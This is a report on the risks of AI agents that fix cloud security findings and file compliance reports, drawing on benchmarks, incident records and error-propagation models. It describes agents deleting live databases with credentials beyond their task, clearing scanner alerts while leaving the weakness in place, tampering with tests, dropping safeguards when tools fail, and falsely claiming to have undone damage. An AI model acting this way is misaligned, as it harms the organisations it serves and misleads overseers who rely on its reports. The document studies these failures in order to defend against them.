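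The type of task mattered too. On tasks that change a single object, such as a code branch or a build file, agents exceeded the scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs, depending on the category. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic settings and 77.2% for infrastructure settings such as capacity and alerts. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to shared controls, where a change meant for one service also affects others. Many cloud security settings are also shared, such as a firewall rule that protects several machines.

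### Why hints of danger hardly mattered

In UnderSpecBench, agents were barely more careful when there were signs that a mistake would be severe. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared one. When they acted, they were safe in 42.4% and 43.0% of runs, respectively. Outright refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%.

Ji and colleagues explain this by when agents stop to ask. If the target is unclear, the agent can see three candidate buckets and ask which one the user means. A warning that the system is in production leaves no missing detail to ask about, because the agent already has an object and an operation, and the higher stakes do not make either look wrong. The agents' behaviour fits this account, as they asked more often when the target was vaguer but about as often at both levels of blast radius.

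Training may also contribute. The researchers argue that rewarding models for completed tasks encourages them to act and does little to teach restraint, though they did not test this. The experiment also doesn't show that agents would ignore every warning, because it used only two levels of blast radius and varied them only through wording. A blunt instruction to ask before changing production systems might work better.

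The agent program also affected how often a model asked the user a question. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex program but in 10.5% inside OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a tool. On this evidence, a company cannot assume that an agent will pause because a resource is important, so it has to build in any pause it wants before changes to production.

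### Breaking a service that worked

An agent that changes only the right attribute on the right bucket will still take the shop's pictures offline. The shop's staff may not notice at first, because their browsers keep copies of pictures they have already loaded, while new customers see blank squares. An agent could miss the problem too if it tests the website through a service that stores copies. A better test is to request a picture directly from the bucket's public address before and after the change, as a first-time visitor's browser would.

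The shop can satisfy both the rule and its customers by putting the pictures behind a content delivery network, a service that fetches files from the bucket and passes them to visitors. Only that network then needs permission to read the bucket. The agent has to set up the network, give it access and change the picture addresses on the website before it closes the bucket to everyone else. If it closes the bucket first, it clears the finding at once, but the pictures stop loading.

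In their repair experiments, Chauhan and Alsaid et al. judged the repairs without deploying them, so their results cannot show how many of the successful repairs would have caused an outage.

If the bucket contains only product pictures, the right response could be to leave it public and record an exception in the scanner. The scanner cannot make that decision, and the agent can make it only if it has information about what the bucket is for.

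### Silencing the alert

An exception is also the quickest way to make a finding disappear without a fix. Checkov, for example, skips a rule for a resource if the file contains a skip comment for that rule. This is reasonable for a bucket of product pictures that is meant to be public, but the same comment can hide the finding on a bucket of customer records.

Alsaid and colleagues looked for less obvious versions of this. They gave each of three models a Terraform file and one Checkov finding, and asked for the smallest patch that would resolve it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cleared the finding in 80 of 96 cases (83.3%). The researchers then examined the repairs for which they could compare Terraform's plans before and after the patch.

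Of 14 such repairs to real-world files, 10 removed the alert but left the weakness in place. The researchers call these deceptive fixes, though the term does not imply that the model meant to deceive. In nine of the 10, an access policy used an asterisk to grant a permission over every resource. The model rearranged the policy so that the asterisk was somewhere the rule did not check, and the permission remained as broad as before. These repairs also passed Terraform's own checks. GPT-4o produced nine deceptive fixes out of 14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced eight, so the problem was not limited to one model.

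The rate of 10 in 14 is probably too high as a general estimate. After the researchers added the missing components that had prevented many previews, they could judge another 31 repairs by the first model. None were deceptive, which brings the rate down to 10 in 45. They also found no deceptive fixes among 23 repairs of files in which they had planted a known fault. How often deceptive fixes occur seems to depend heavily on the rule. A rule that tests how a policy is written is easier to satisfy by accident than one that tests what the policy allows.

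A complete rescan can help identify deceptive fixes. Nine of the 10 deceptive fixes caused at least one new finding, but so did 10 of the 23 correct repairs in the inserted-fault set. Alsaid and colleagues recommend a more direct test, which uses a policy simulator to calculate who can do what before and after the change.

Newer models are much more capable than these three, but capability alone does not remove the tendency to pass the test without doing the work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that agents often tailor their solutions to the automated tests that check their work, or tamper with the tests. It cites a finding by Kunvar Thaman that in 72% of such episodes the model's written reasoning openly justified the shortcut. A reviewer who relies on the agent's explanation may therefore find the shortcut presented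 as a sound solution.

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure this. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

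GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives more cheating rates from the same tracker: 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, Gemini 75% and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Neither benchmark measures how often agents silence cloud alerts, so a buyer can use them to compare models but not to predict that rate. Even at a 4% rate, an agent handling 1,000 findings would take a shortcut on about 40 of them, and many of those would appear in the records as resolved.

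### When the first fix fails

Agents rarely stop at one attempt, and Chauhan's results show why developers let them continue. With the feedback method, Claude Opus 4.6 repaired 17 of the 50 Terraform files on its first attempt, 28 more on the second and one more on the third. Retrying occasionally made the result worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed with feedback on three files that it repaired with a single plain request, because it overcorrected after a failed first attempt. Feedback let it repair 15 other files, though, for a net gain of 12.

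Longer loops can undo earlier work. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) had two models from late 2024 write Terraform files and then revise them for up to five rounds, with error messages from Terraform and Checkov after each. A security check passed and then failed in a later round in 13.8% of the 5,968 sequences on a loose count and 3.3% on a strict one.

The two counts differ when a file has several resources of the same kind. If two buckets are encrypted and a revision leaves one unencrypted, the loose count records a loss, while the strict count records one only if both buckets fail the check. Agyekum and Santos regard the strict count's 3.3% as the defensible figure because the loose count includes many measurement artefacts. But the strict count misses some real damage, such as that one unencrypted bucket, so the true rate probably lies between the two.

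Large rewrites were the main warning sign. Rounds in which a passing check began to fail changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 in other rounds. In most cases, the model had added, removed or renamed whole resources while trying to fix something else, which removed security settings. The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% at the start to 83.1% after three rounds, then barely changed, ending at 82.6% after the fifth. The researchers recommend stopping after three rounds. They also suggest, but did not test, locking the settings that already pass so that a model can change only the failing ones.

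An agent with access to live tools can also try a completely different route, which may leave out a safeguard. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, gave agents running on seven language models tasks that required a protective step first. The agent had to back up a file before editing it, scan a document before uploading it, or verify access before querying a database. The researchers then made tools fail.

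When the protective step failed, the agents went on without the protection in 41 of 249 runs, or 16%. When a random step failed, they did so in 9 of 247. The agents still completed the requested task in 39 of those 50 runs, where a check of the end result would have found nothing wrong. In a further experiment, agents kept planning the unprotected operation in 68 runs after receiving an accurate message that the protection was missing.

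The tasks did not involve cloud settings, but a similar failure could happen in remediation. A careful agent saves the old access policy on the shop's bucket before replacing it. If the save fails because a storage service is overloaded, the agent may replace the policy anyway and close the finding, leaving the shop without the copy it needs to restore its website.

Ma and colleagues also tested a program outside the model that tracked which protections each operation required and blocked the operation until there was evidence that they were in place. The agents lost a protection 97 times in 288 runs without this program and never in 576 runs with it. The agents could still look for another route, but the program blocked any that left out the backup or the scan.

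## Cases in which agents or automation caused damage

There are no known, well-documented cases of an agent misfiling a compliance report or of a dedicated remediation agent causing an outage. The closest cases involve general coding agents with access to live cloud systems. For compliance reports, the best evidence comes from conventional software and from firms that misapplied a rule for years.

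The lack of direct cases is weak evidence that these agents are safe. Many of them still draft or propose rather than act, and a bank that misfiled a SAR could not lawfully tell the public about it. Such errors usually become public when a regulator penalises the firm, which can take a long time. Merrill Lynch began using a wrong reporting threshold in 2009 and was penalised in 2023. A similar mistake by an agent today could stay hidden from the public well into the 2030s.

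| Case and year it began | What went wrong | Time until someone noticed | Further time until repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, 2026 | An agent deleted a live database | Within 10 minutes | Up to 3 days |
| AWS Cost Explorer, 2025 | An agent reportedly deleted a live environment | Not public | 13 hours in total |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | A change sent to every server broke part of the network | 3 minutes | 22 minutes |
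| Commonwealth Bank cash reports, 2012 | Software skipped a new type of deposit | 2 years 9 months | 6 weeks |
| Commonwealth Bank monitoring, 2012 | A data merge left a field blank | 20 months | 16 months |
| Merrill Lynch threshold, 2009 | The firm used $25,000 instead of $5,000 | Nearly 11 years | Same month |
| Merrill Lynch alert scores, 2020 or earlier | The firm ignored alerts below a cut-off | April 2020 at the latest | 3 years 8 months |

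The cloud failures stopped something people were using, so someone noticed quickly, at least in the two cases with a public timeline. The reporting errors led to missing reports, which people notice only if they check for them.

### PocketOS: a database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion of the company's production data to April 24, 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the next day, while the data was still missing.

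The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding program, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, it ran into a credential that did not match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, or storage disk, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It used an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task. The volume held the live customer database. The deletion took a single command and, according to Crane, nine seconds.

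PocketOS had created the token to manage its web addresses, but the token could also delete any disk in the account. Crane writes that Railway did not let customers restrict tokens and gave no warning of what this one could do. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

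Railway gave customers who deleted a volume in its dashboard 48 hours to undo the deletion. But the agent used the API, the interface through which programs control the service, where deletions ran immediately, without confirmation, and could not be undone.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and the backups had disappeared from the dashboard. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

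The data was recovered, apparently in full, by April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway keeps a second set of backups off-site for disasters, and Abdelwahab explains that the agent's command had only made the backups look unavailable. Some coverage, such as Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026), wrongly describes three months of records as permanently lost.

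Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and the press widely quoted its reply as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked whether another environment shared the volume. This may be right, but the reply is not a record of what led to the command. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the conversation so far, and the explanation would be fluent even if it were wrong.

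The agent's instructions included a rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. The wording the agent quoted refers to commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule arguably did not cover a request to a cloud provider. In any case, the rule was only text that the model was supposed to follow, and neither Cursor nor Railway enforced it. Crane argues that such text cannot be the only safeguard.

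Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API and to the backups. If that delay had applied at the time, PocketOS could have undone the deletion on its own on Friday afternoon.

### AWS Cost Explorer: two accounts of one outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working for about 13 hours in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times and Amazon give different explanations for the outage.

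The newspaper reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to the system. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

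Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and denies that AI was the cause. The engineer had a role with broader permissions than expected, and Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It adds that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, that the outage affected one service, and that no customer contacted the company about it.

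These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, which acknowledges that they were involved. In its statement, it did not say whether Kiro deleted the environment. The excessive permissions made the deletion possible and the agent's choice caused it, so a full account should include both.

Amazon told reporters it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public statement gives no figures on this. The Decoder questions Amazon's account because the company made peer review mandatory for production access only after the incident. That is a weak argument, since a company might well do the same after a purely human mistake, but the new rule does suggest that mandatory peer review was the missing control.

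Important details are still not public, including what the engineers asked Kiro to do and when they noticed the problem. It is therefore unclear how much of the 13 hours passed before they noticed the deletion and how much they spent rebuilding the system. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both versions and gives only an approximate date.

The Financial Times also described a separate incident involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and no public evidence settles the dispute.

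### Deletions that single users reported

Two more cases each rest on one user's post. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, johanstivenrengifo describes asking Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. The agent reportedly deleted the database and its disk, which held about 400 MB of backups of a production database, and replaced them with an empty disk. If the post is accurate, this is the closest known example of a troubleshooting agent breaking the system it was examining.

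Abdelwahab writes that this agent holds every destructive operation for the user to review. It is unclear from the post whether the user approved such an operation, so the safeguard may have failed, or the user may have approved the operation without checking it. The user later marked the problem as solved without explaining how.

The second case comes from a July 2026 Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) summarises for a Russian security news site in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It is my fault"). The title is how the agent reported the damage. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands on its own while it reworked some pages.

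The agent used Prisma, a tool that compares versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma empties and rebuilds a scratch database, but the agent gave it the address of the live database. Within about ten minutes, Prisma had reset all 22 tables, including the site's users and reviews. Two tables were not recreated because the files Prisma rebuilt from were out of date. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources.

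The account is consistent with how Prisma works, but a single Reddit post is weak evidence. If it is accurate, the agent never issued a command to delete anything, so a rule that blocked only obvious delete commands would not have stopped it.

### Cloudflare: a security fix and a harmless-looking side change

Cloudflare carries and filters web traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Its outage on December 5, 2025 happened while its engineers were doing much the same job as a remediation agent, though no agent was involved. Cloudflare (2025) gives a minute-by-minute account.

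Cloudflare's engineers wanted to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The company's firewall holds part of each incoming request in memory while it checks for attacks. The engineers were raising the size of that part from 128 KB to 1 MB so that the firewall could inspect larger requests. They made the change gradually, server by server.

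During the rollout, Cloudflare's engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off through a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds. On Cloudflare's older servers, this second change triggered a programming error that had gone undetected for years. The software correctly skipped the disabled test rules, but then tried to read their results, which did not exist.

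The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers identified the cause, reversed the change at 09:11, and restored all traffic by 09:12. During the outage, affected websites returned error messages to nearly every visitor. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

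The outage came from a side change that the engineers made so the fix could go ahead, not from the fix itself. They followed an established emergency procedure for disabling rules, but nobody had ever applied it to a rule of this type. Remediation agents also make side changes when something blocks a fix, and they may treat those changes less carefully than the fix.

According to *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), a change to database permissions set off an outage of more than two hours. Cloudflare then decided to release configuration changes in stages, as it already did with software, but it had not finished the work by December 5. Two weeks later, it set out a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small" and gave it priority over everything else.

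### Commonwealth Bank: 53,506 missing reports from one missing code

The most detailed public record of a reporting failure is the statement of facts that Commonwealth Bank and AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, agreed on in 2018. It accompanies Commonwealth Bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018).

Australian banks must report every cash transaction of A$10,000 or more within ten business days. In May 2012 the bank introduced machines that count deposited cash and credit it to an account immediately. Its reporting software searched the machines' records for the two transaction codes that marked cash deposits and generated a report for each deposit that reached the A$10,000 threshold. This worked when the bank tested it at launch.

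In November 2012 Commonwealth Bank introduced a third code for some cash deposits, to get rid of an error message that customers were seeing in online banking. Nobody added the new code to the software's search for deposits to report, so for almost three years the software reported none of the deposits with that code. The bank missed 53,506 reports on deposits worth A$624.7 million, and attributed all of them to this one error (Commonwealth Bank, 2017).

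Whoever introduced the code did not need access to the reporting software, so limits on which systems an agent can change would not have prevented the failure. A compliance agent that finds deposits by searching for a list of codes would also miss every deposit whose code is not on the list.

The missing reports represented about 95% of the reportable deposits made through the machines, but they equalled only 2.3% of the roughly 2.3 million cash reports that the bank filed over the period, so the total would not have looked suspicious. There was also no sudden drop, because the error began when the bank had only about 58 of the machines. Comparing the number of large deposits with the number of reports for each machine would have revealed the problem within weeks.

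AUSTRAC discovered the missing cash reports by chance. On August 7, 2015, the bank filed a suspicious matter report, the Australian equivalent of a SAR, that mentioned two large machine deposits. AUSTRAC looked for the matching cash reports, could not find them, and contacted the bank on August 11. The bank traced the cause, reported it to AUSTRAC on September 8, and had filed all the missing reports by September 24.

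The late reports were much less useful because investigators could no longer trace the money. Of the 53,506 reports, 1,656 concerned transactions or accounts connected with money-laundering syndicates that the federal police were investigating.

A second error in the same period weakened the bank's search for suspicious activity. In October 2012, while merging data from two systems, the bank left one field blank for 778,370 accounts. Some monitoring rules depended on that field, which recorded whether an account was personal or commercial, so the software did not always raise the alerts it should have.

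Bank staff discovered the problem in June 2014 and corrected the faulty code by September, but did not finish filling in the blank fields until October 2015. Nobody knows how many transactions went unmonitored, so the bank cannot tell how many reports it should have filed.

Staff at the bank also made a systematic error that did not involve software. Its monitoring team had a policy of not filing a new suspicious matter report if it had reported similar behaviour by the same customer within the previous three months. The team wrongly believed that the law allowed this. Because of the policy, the bank filed 18 reports late and never filed another 22. An agent that followed the team's written procedures would have made the same mistake.

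The bank agreed to pay a A$700 million penalty. This covered all the breaches the bank admitted, including failing to assess the risks of the machines and to limit how much cash people could deposit in them, so the penalty was not for the missing code alone.

### Merrill Lynch: two thresholds that hid suspicious activity

The American brokerage Merrill Lynch failed to file some suspicious activity reports (SARs), first because of a wrong threshold and later because of a badly chosen one. Bank of America merged with Merrill Lynch in 2009, and a parent company within the group took over the brokerage's SAR policies and filings.

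American brokerage firms must report suspected crime that involves $5,000 or more. For national banks, the threshold is $25,000 when the bank cannot identify a suspect and no insider is involved. After the merger, Merrill Lynch applied the banks' threshold. FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, found that Merrill Lynch failed to file nearly 1,500 suspicious activity reports (SARs) between January 2009 and November 2019, when the firm discovered and corrected the mistake. The unreported activity included forged cheques, identity theft and internet scams.

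The SEC (2023), the federal securities regulator, gives the number only as "hundreds". Merrill Lynch paid $6 million to each regulator without admitting or denying the findings. Neither regulator says whether staff or software applied the threshold, so the case shows how long a wrong rule can last rather than how automation fails. A test case just above the correct threshold would have exposed the error.

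The second failure did involve software. From April 2020 to September 2024, Merrill Lynch relied on a Bank of America program called Event Processor. It grouped related alerts and gave each group a risk score, and the firm investigated only groups that scored 20 or more. According to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026), the firm's analyses had shown by April 2020 that some lower-scoring groups would have led to SARs. The companies did not lower the cut-off until December 2023.

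As a result, Merrill Lynch failed to file hundreds of SARs on activity involving hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of that activity was cash structuring like that in the restaurant example. The firm later reviewed the groups it had ignored and filed many of the missing reports. It paid $7.5 million in June 2026, again without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

The firm had checked some of the alerts below the cut-off, which would normally catch such a problem, but nobody had to act on the results. A bank that samples the alerts its agent has closed could end up in the same position unless it decides in advance how many missed reports will force a change.

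### A study of 547 failures of coding agents

Individual cases become known because someone found them remarkable. Two collections try to give a wider picture, although both have gaps of their own.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 issues that users reported on the public GitHub pages of 13 AI coding tools and models. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, which left 789. Three people reviewed these by hand and confirmed 547. The study covers only harm during ordinary work, not attacks.

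The researchers rated 326 of the 547 incidents (60%) as high or critical in severity. An incident could fall into several categories. In 221 incidents the agent broke an explicit instruction, in 134 it destroyed something, and in 100 it got around an access restriction. In 86, the agent claimed without evidence to have done something, which the researchers label deception without implying intent.

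A developer asked Claude Code to set up resources on Microsoft Azure for a 35 MB development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and created duplicates of other services, without warning about the cost. It had permission to create resources, and nothing capped the spending. The setup worked throughout, so the first sign of a problem was a $2,400 bill six months later, for a setup that should have cost around $30.

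In another incident, a developer told an agent to add new code to a live service without modifying anything that existed. The agent changed a configuration file, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent falsely claimed to have undone the change, which made the damage worse. It also added a software library that could not run on that platform, which crashed the service until the developer rolled it back.

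More than 65% of the incidents arose while agents were fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems, which are both similar to cloud remediation. This does not show that such tasks are the most dangerous, because the study has no count of the tasks that went well. If developers mostly use agents to fix bugs, most failures will occur during bug fixing even if every task carries the same risk. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they cannot compare the risk of different tasks, but elsewhere in the paper they claim that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly" with an agent's autonomy, which their data cannot support.

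The sample is skewed in other ways too. People rarely file an issue about a small or invisible error, which inflates the share of severe ones. Companies that use agents on their internal systems tend to handle failures privately. A few popular tools, especially Claude Code, account for much of the data, and many issues omit which model was running.

The causes of the failures are less certain than the counts. The researchers attribute 45% of incidents to agents giving too little weight to the user's instructions, but they inferred this from users' descriptions and had no access to the agents' internal records. When they examined 15 incidents more closely, they traced nine to the model and six to the software around it.

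### Cyera's 188 cases

The second collection, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), comes from Cyera, which sells data security software and so has an interest in the problem looking serious. The researchers searched incident databases, press reports and online discussions and gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the records, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. They identified 188 cases in which an AI system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

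Deletion was the most common type of damage, with 65 incidents. Another 30 took a service offline or caused physical disruption, and 19 cost money. For example, three agents got stuck in loops and each ran up a $47,000 bill. The researchers attributed 59 incidents to poor access control or agents getting around restrictions, and 22 to exposed data.

The categories add up to 218 cases instead of 188, and Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. Some cases may be counted twice. The collection includes stalled robotaxis, which are not the kind of agent that files reports or changes cloud settings. It also includes a leak of 3.7 million customer records from the retailer Sears, which the researchers trace to a publicly accessible database or interface behind a chatbot. That is a misconfiguration, and it could leak data without any agent making a mistake.

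The collection's account of PocketOS, published on May 28, describes some of the data as permanently lost, although Railway had restored it a month earlier. This is only one error, but it concerns the best-known incident in the collection, so the accounts of less famous incidents may contain similar mistakes.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. That is plausible, but growing press interest would produce a similar rise, and nobody knows how many agents were in use in each period. Several of Cyera's examples come from the same GitHub pages that Al Hasan and Biswas searched, so adding the two collections' counts together would be a mistake.

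The incidents most relevant to compliance reports are the 23 that Halamish and Tokarev call silent integrity failures. In these, an agent invented records, faked test results or corrupted data, and nobody noticed at first. A quarterly return with misclassified loans would belong in this group. Halamish and Tokarev believe access problems and data leaks are the most underreported types of incident, but silent failures may be even more underreported, because an organisation has to discover one before it can report it.

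## How one error multiplies before anyone stops it

Some wrong actions do all their damage at once, like the command that deleted PocketOS's database. More often, the total damage depends on how far the error spreads. An agent can apply one misread rule to every case it handles. A wrong closing figure in one report can become the opening figure in the next. A wrong change to a setting can break the services that depend on it. Other agents can also copy the mistake from work they share.

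### Speed and time to stop

For an agent that keeps acting, a simple formula shows how far it can get:

Objects affected = actions per minute × objects per action × time to stop

Time to stop is the number of minutes from the first wrong action until the agent halts, including the time people need to notice the problem, decide what to do and shut the agent down. The formula counts every object the agent changes, rightly or wrongly, so it gives an upper limit on the direct damage. A cap on the number of changes lowers that limit if the agent reaches the cap before anyone stops it.

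Suppose a remediation agent makes 12 fixes a minute, each to one storage bucket, and an engineer stops it after 20 minutes. It will have changed 12 × 1 × 20 = 240 buckets. The number of objects each action changes is easy to overlook. If the agent instead edits shared templates, each used by five buckets, it changes 1,200 buckets in the same time.

### Common-cause errors

How many of the 240 fixes are wrong depends on whether the agent's mistakes are independent. Suppose each fix has a 5% chance of being wrong, regardless of the others. The agent might occasionally confuse two bucket names, for example. On average, 240 × 0.05 = 12 fixes will be wrong. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is √(240 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.4, so most runs end with between 9 and 15 wrong fixes.

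Now suppose the agent reads a rule once at the start, has a 5% chance of misreading it, and applies its reading to all 240 buckets. The average is still 12 wrong fixes per run, but about 19 runs in 20 have none and the rest have 240. This is a common-cause error, one mistake repeated in every action based on it.

The table shows what happens to each kind of error if a cap stops the agent after 10 changes.

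| Kind of error | Average number wrong, no cap | Likely outcomes, no cap | Average number wrong, cap of 10 | Likely outcomes, cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12 | Usually 9 to 15 wrong | 0.5 | None wrong in 60% of runs, one or two in 39% |
| Common-cause | 12 | None wrong in 95% of runs, all 240 in 5% | 0.5 | None wrong in 95% of runs, all 10 in 5% |

The cap reduces both averages by a factor of 24 because the agent does 1/24 of the work. Its main benefit is in the worst case, where a common-cause error damages 10 buckets instead of 240. The pause also gives someone a chance to check the fixes. If all 10 are wrong in the same way, a person who carefully checks any one of them will find the problem. If errors are independent, a person who checks one fix will find a mistake only 5% of the time.

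Both agents are right 95% of the time on average, so their accuracy scores don't show that only one of them can break every bucket in a single run.

Real agents probably fall somewhere in between. If any two fixes have a correlation of ρ, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) becomes

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

where n is the number of fixes and p is the chance that one is wrong. A correlation of 0 gives the independent case and a correlation of 1 gives the common-cause case. At a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation for 240 fixes rises from 3.4 to about 17, so a run with 30 or 40 wrong fixes would not be surprising.

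The mistakes the strongest models still make seem to be the kind that repeats. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tests agents on building financial spreadsheets. Misreading the task or poor professional judgement caused 85% of the wrong attempts by the Claude and GPT agents, and errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet caused 13%. For the weaker agents, which ran on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen models, the shares were 52% and 47%.

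The benchmark's tasks are separate, so its results do not show whether an agent would misread the same rule a thousand times. That seems likely if every case comes with the same ambiguous wording. Running ten copies of the agent would not help much, because copies of one model tend to read the wording the same way. People also repeat one mistake across many cases, as Merrill Lynch did with its reporting threshold, but an agent can apply the wrong reading to a year's cases in an afternoon.

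### Inheritance: last month's mistake in this month's books

An account's closing balance for a month is its opening balance plus that month's transactions, and it becomes the next month's opening balance. Suppose an agent records a $10,000 payment twice in January and makes no other mistake all year. Unless someone corrects the entry, all 12 month-end balances will be wrong by $10,000. Stopping the agent in February would not fix the later balances, because the duplicate payment would still be in the books.

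Penrose, an AI company in New York, tested models on this in 2025. Its benchmark, AccountingBench, used a year of financial data from a real software company with revenue in the millions. Each model had to close the books month after month, and Penrose compared its balances with a human accountant's.

Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes results showing that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the human's after the first month. Every model accumulated errors over the following months, and balances ended up more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars.

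A rough calculation suggests that early errors caused new ones. If each month had added a new 1% error in a random direction, the errors would have partly cancelled, leaving a gap of about 3.5% after 12 months (1% × √12). If every error had gone in the same direction, the gap would have been about 12%. The actual gap was above 15%. These estimates are approximate because the balances changed during the year.

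Penrose's description supports this. The models sometimes recorded transactions before fully interpreting the source data, then had trouble correcting them. Errors already in the books confused the models, which stopped trying to make corrections and made further mistakes.

AccountingBench covers one company and models from 2025, and no known rerun uses current models. *Claude is my accountant now* (Moriarity, 2026) describes a similar experiment with a newer Claude model on the books of the developer's own business, but reports that this data was significantly easier to work with.

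The closest test of recent models is *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). It consists of 10 fictional companies, each frozen at the end of a month, and 160 tasks, such as matching two sets of records or calculating expenses owed but not yet paid. Experienced accountants wrote the tasks and the criteria for each answer. Nine models attempted every task eight times.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. No model got more than 21.5% of the tasks completely right in at least one of its eight attempts, and none got more than 2.6% right in all eight. The best score on the benchmark's public leaderboard, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, has since reached 71.5%, but the leaderboard uses 100 tasks, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Even the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

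These tasks are harder than an ordinary month's work because the accountants planted contradictions in the files and an answer missing one detail does not count as completely right. The benchmark also tests single months, so it cannot show whether newer models still go wrong over a year. But a full year requires very high reliability, since an agent with a 95% chance of closing any one month correctly would have only a 54% chance (0.95 to the power of 12) of completing the year without an error.

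### Dependency: failures that travel between services

The formula for objects affected counts only what the agent changes directly, but services that rely on those objects can also fail. If an agent tightens a firewall rule on a shop's customer database, customers may be unable to log in and therefore unable to check out.

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, propose a way to estimate the blast radius of such an action:

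Blast radius = sum over connected services of (traffic weight × chance of degradation)

The traffic weight is a number from 0 to 1 that reflects how many requests a service receives. The researchers estimate the chance of degradation by simulating the action and measuring the fraction of time the service is much slower or returns many more errors. Suppose the login service has a weight of 0.6 and a 50% chance of degradation, checkout has 0.2 and 50%, and the reviews page has 0.1 and 10%. The blast radius is 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.41, and most of it comes from the login service.

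One experiment used a small social-network application built for research. It tested five kinds of fault, such as a memory leak, 100 times each. When a language model of roughly GPT-4's ability chose a repair and carried it out immediately, it degraded 25.6% of the services that had been healthy. With the memory leak, the share was 35%, because restarting the faulty service disrupted three downstream services.

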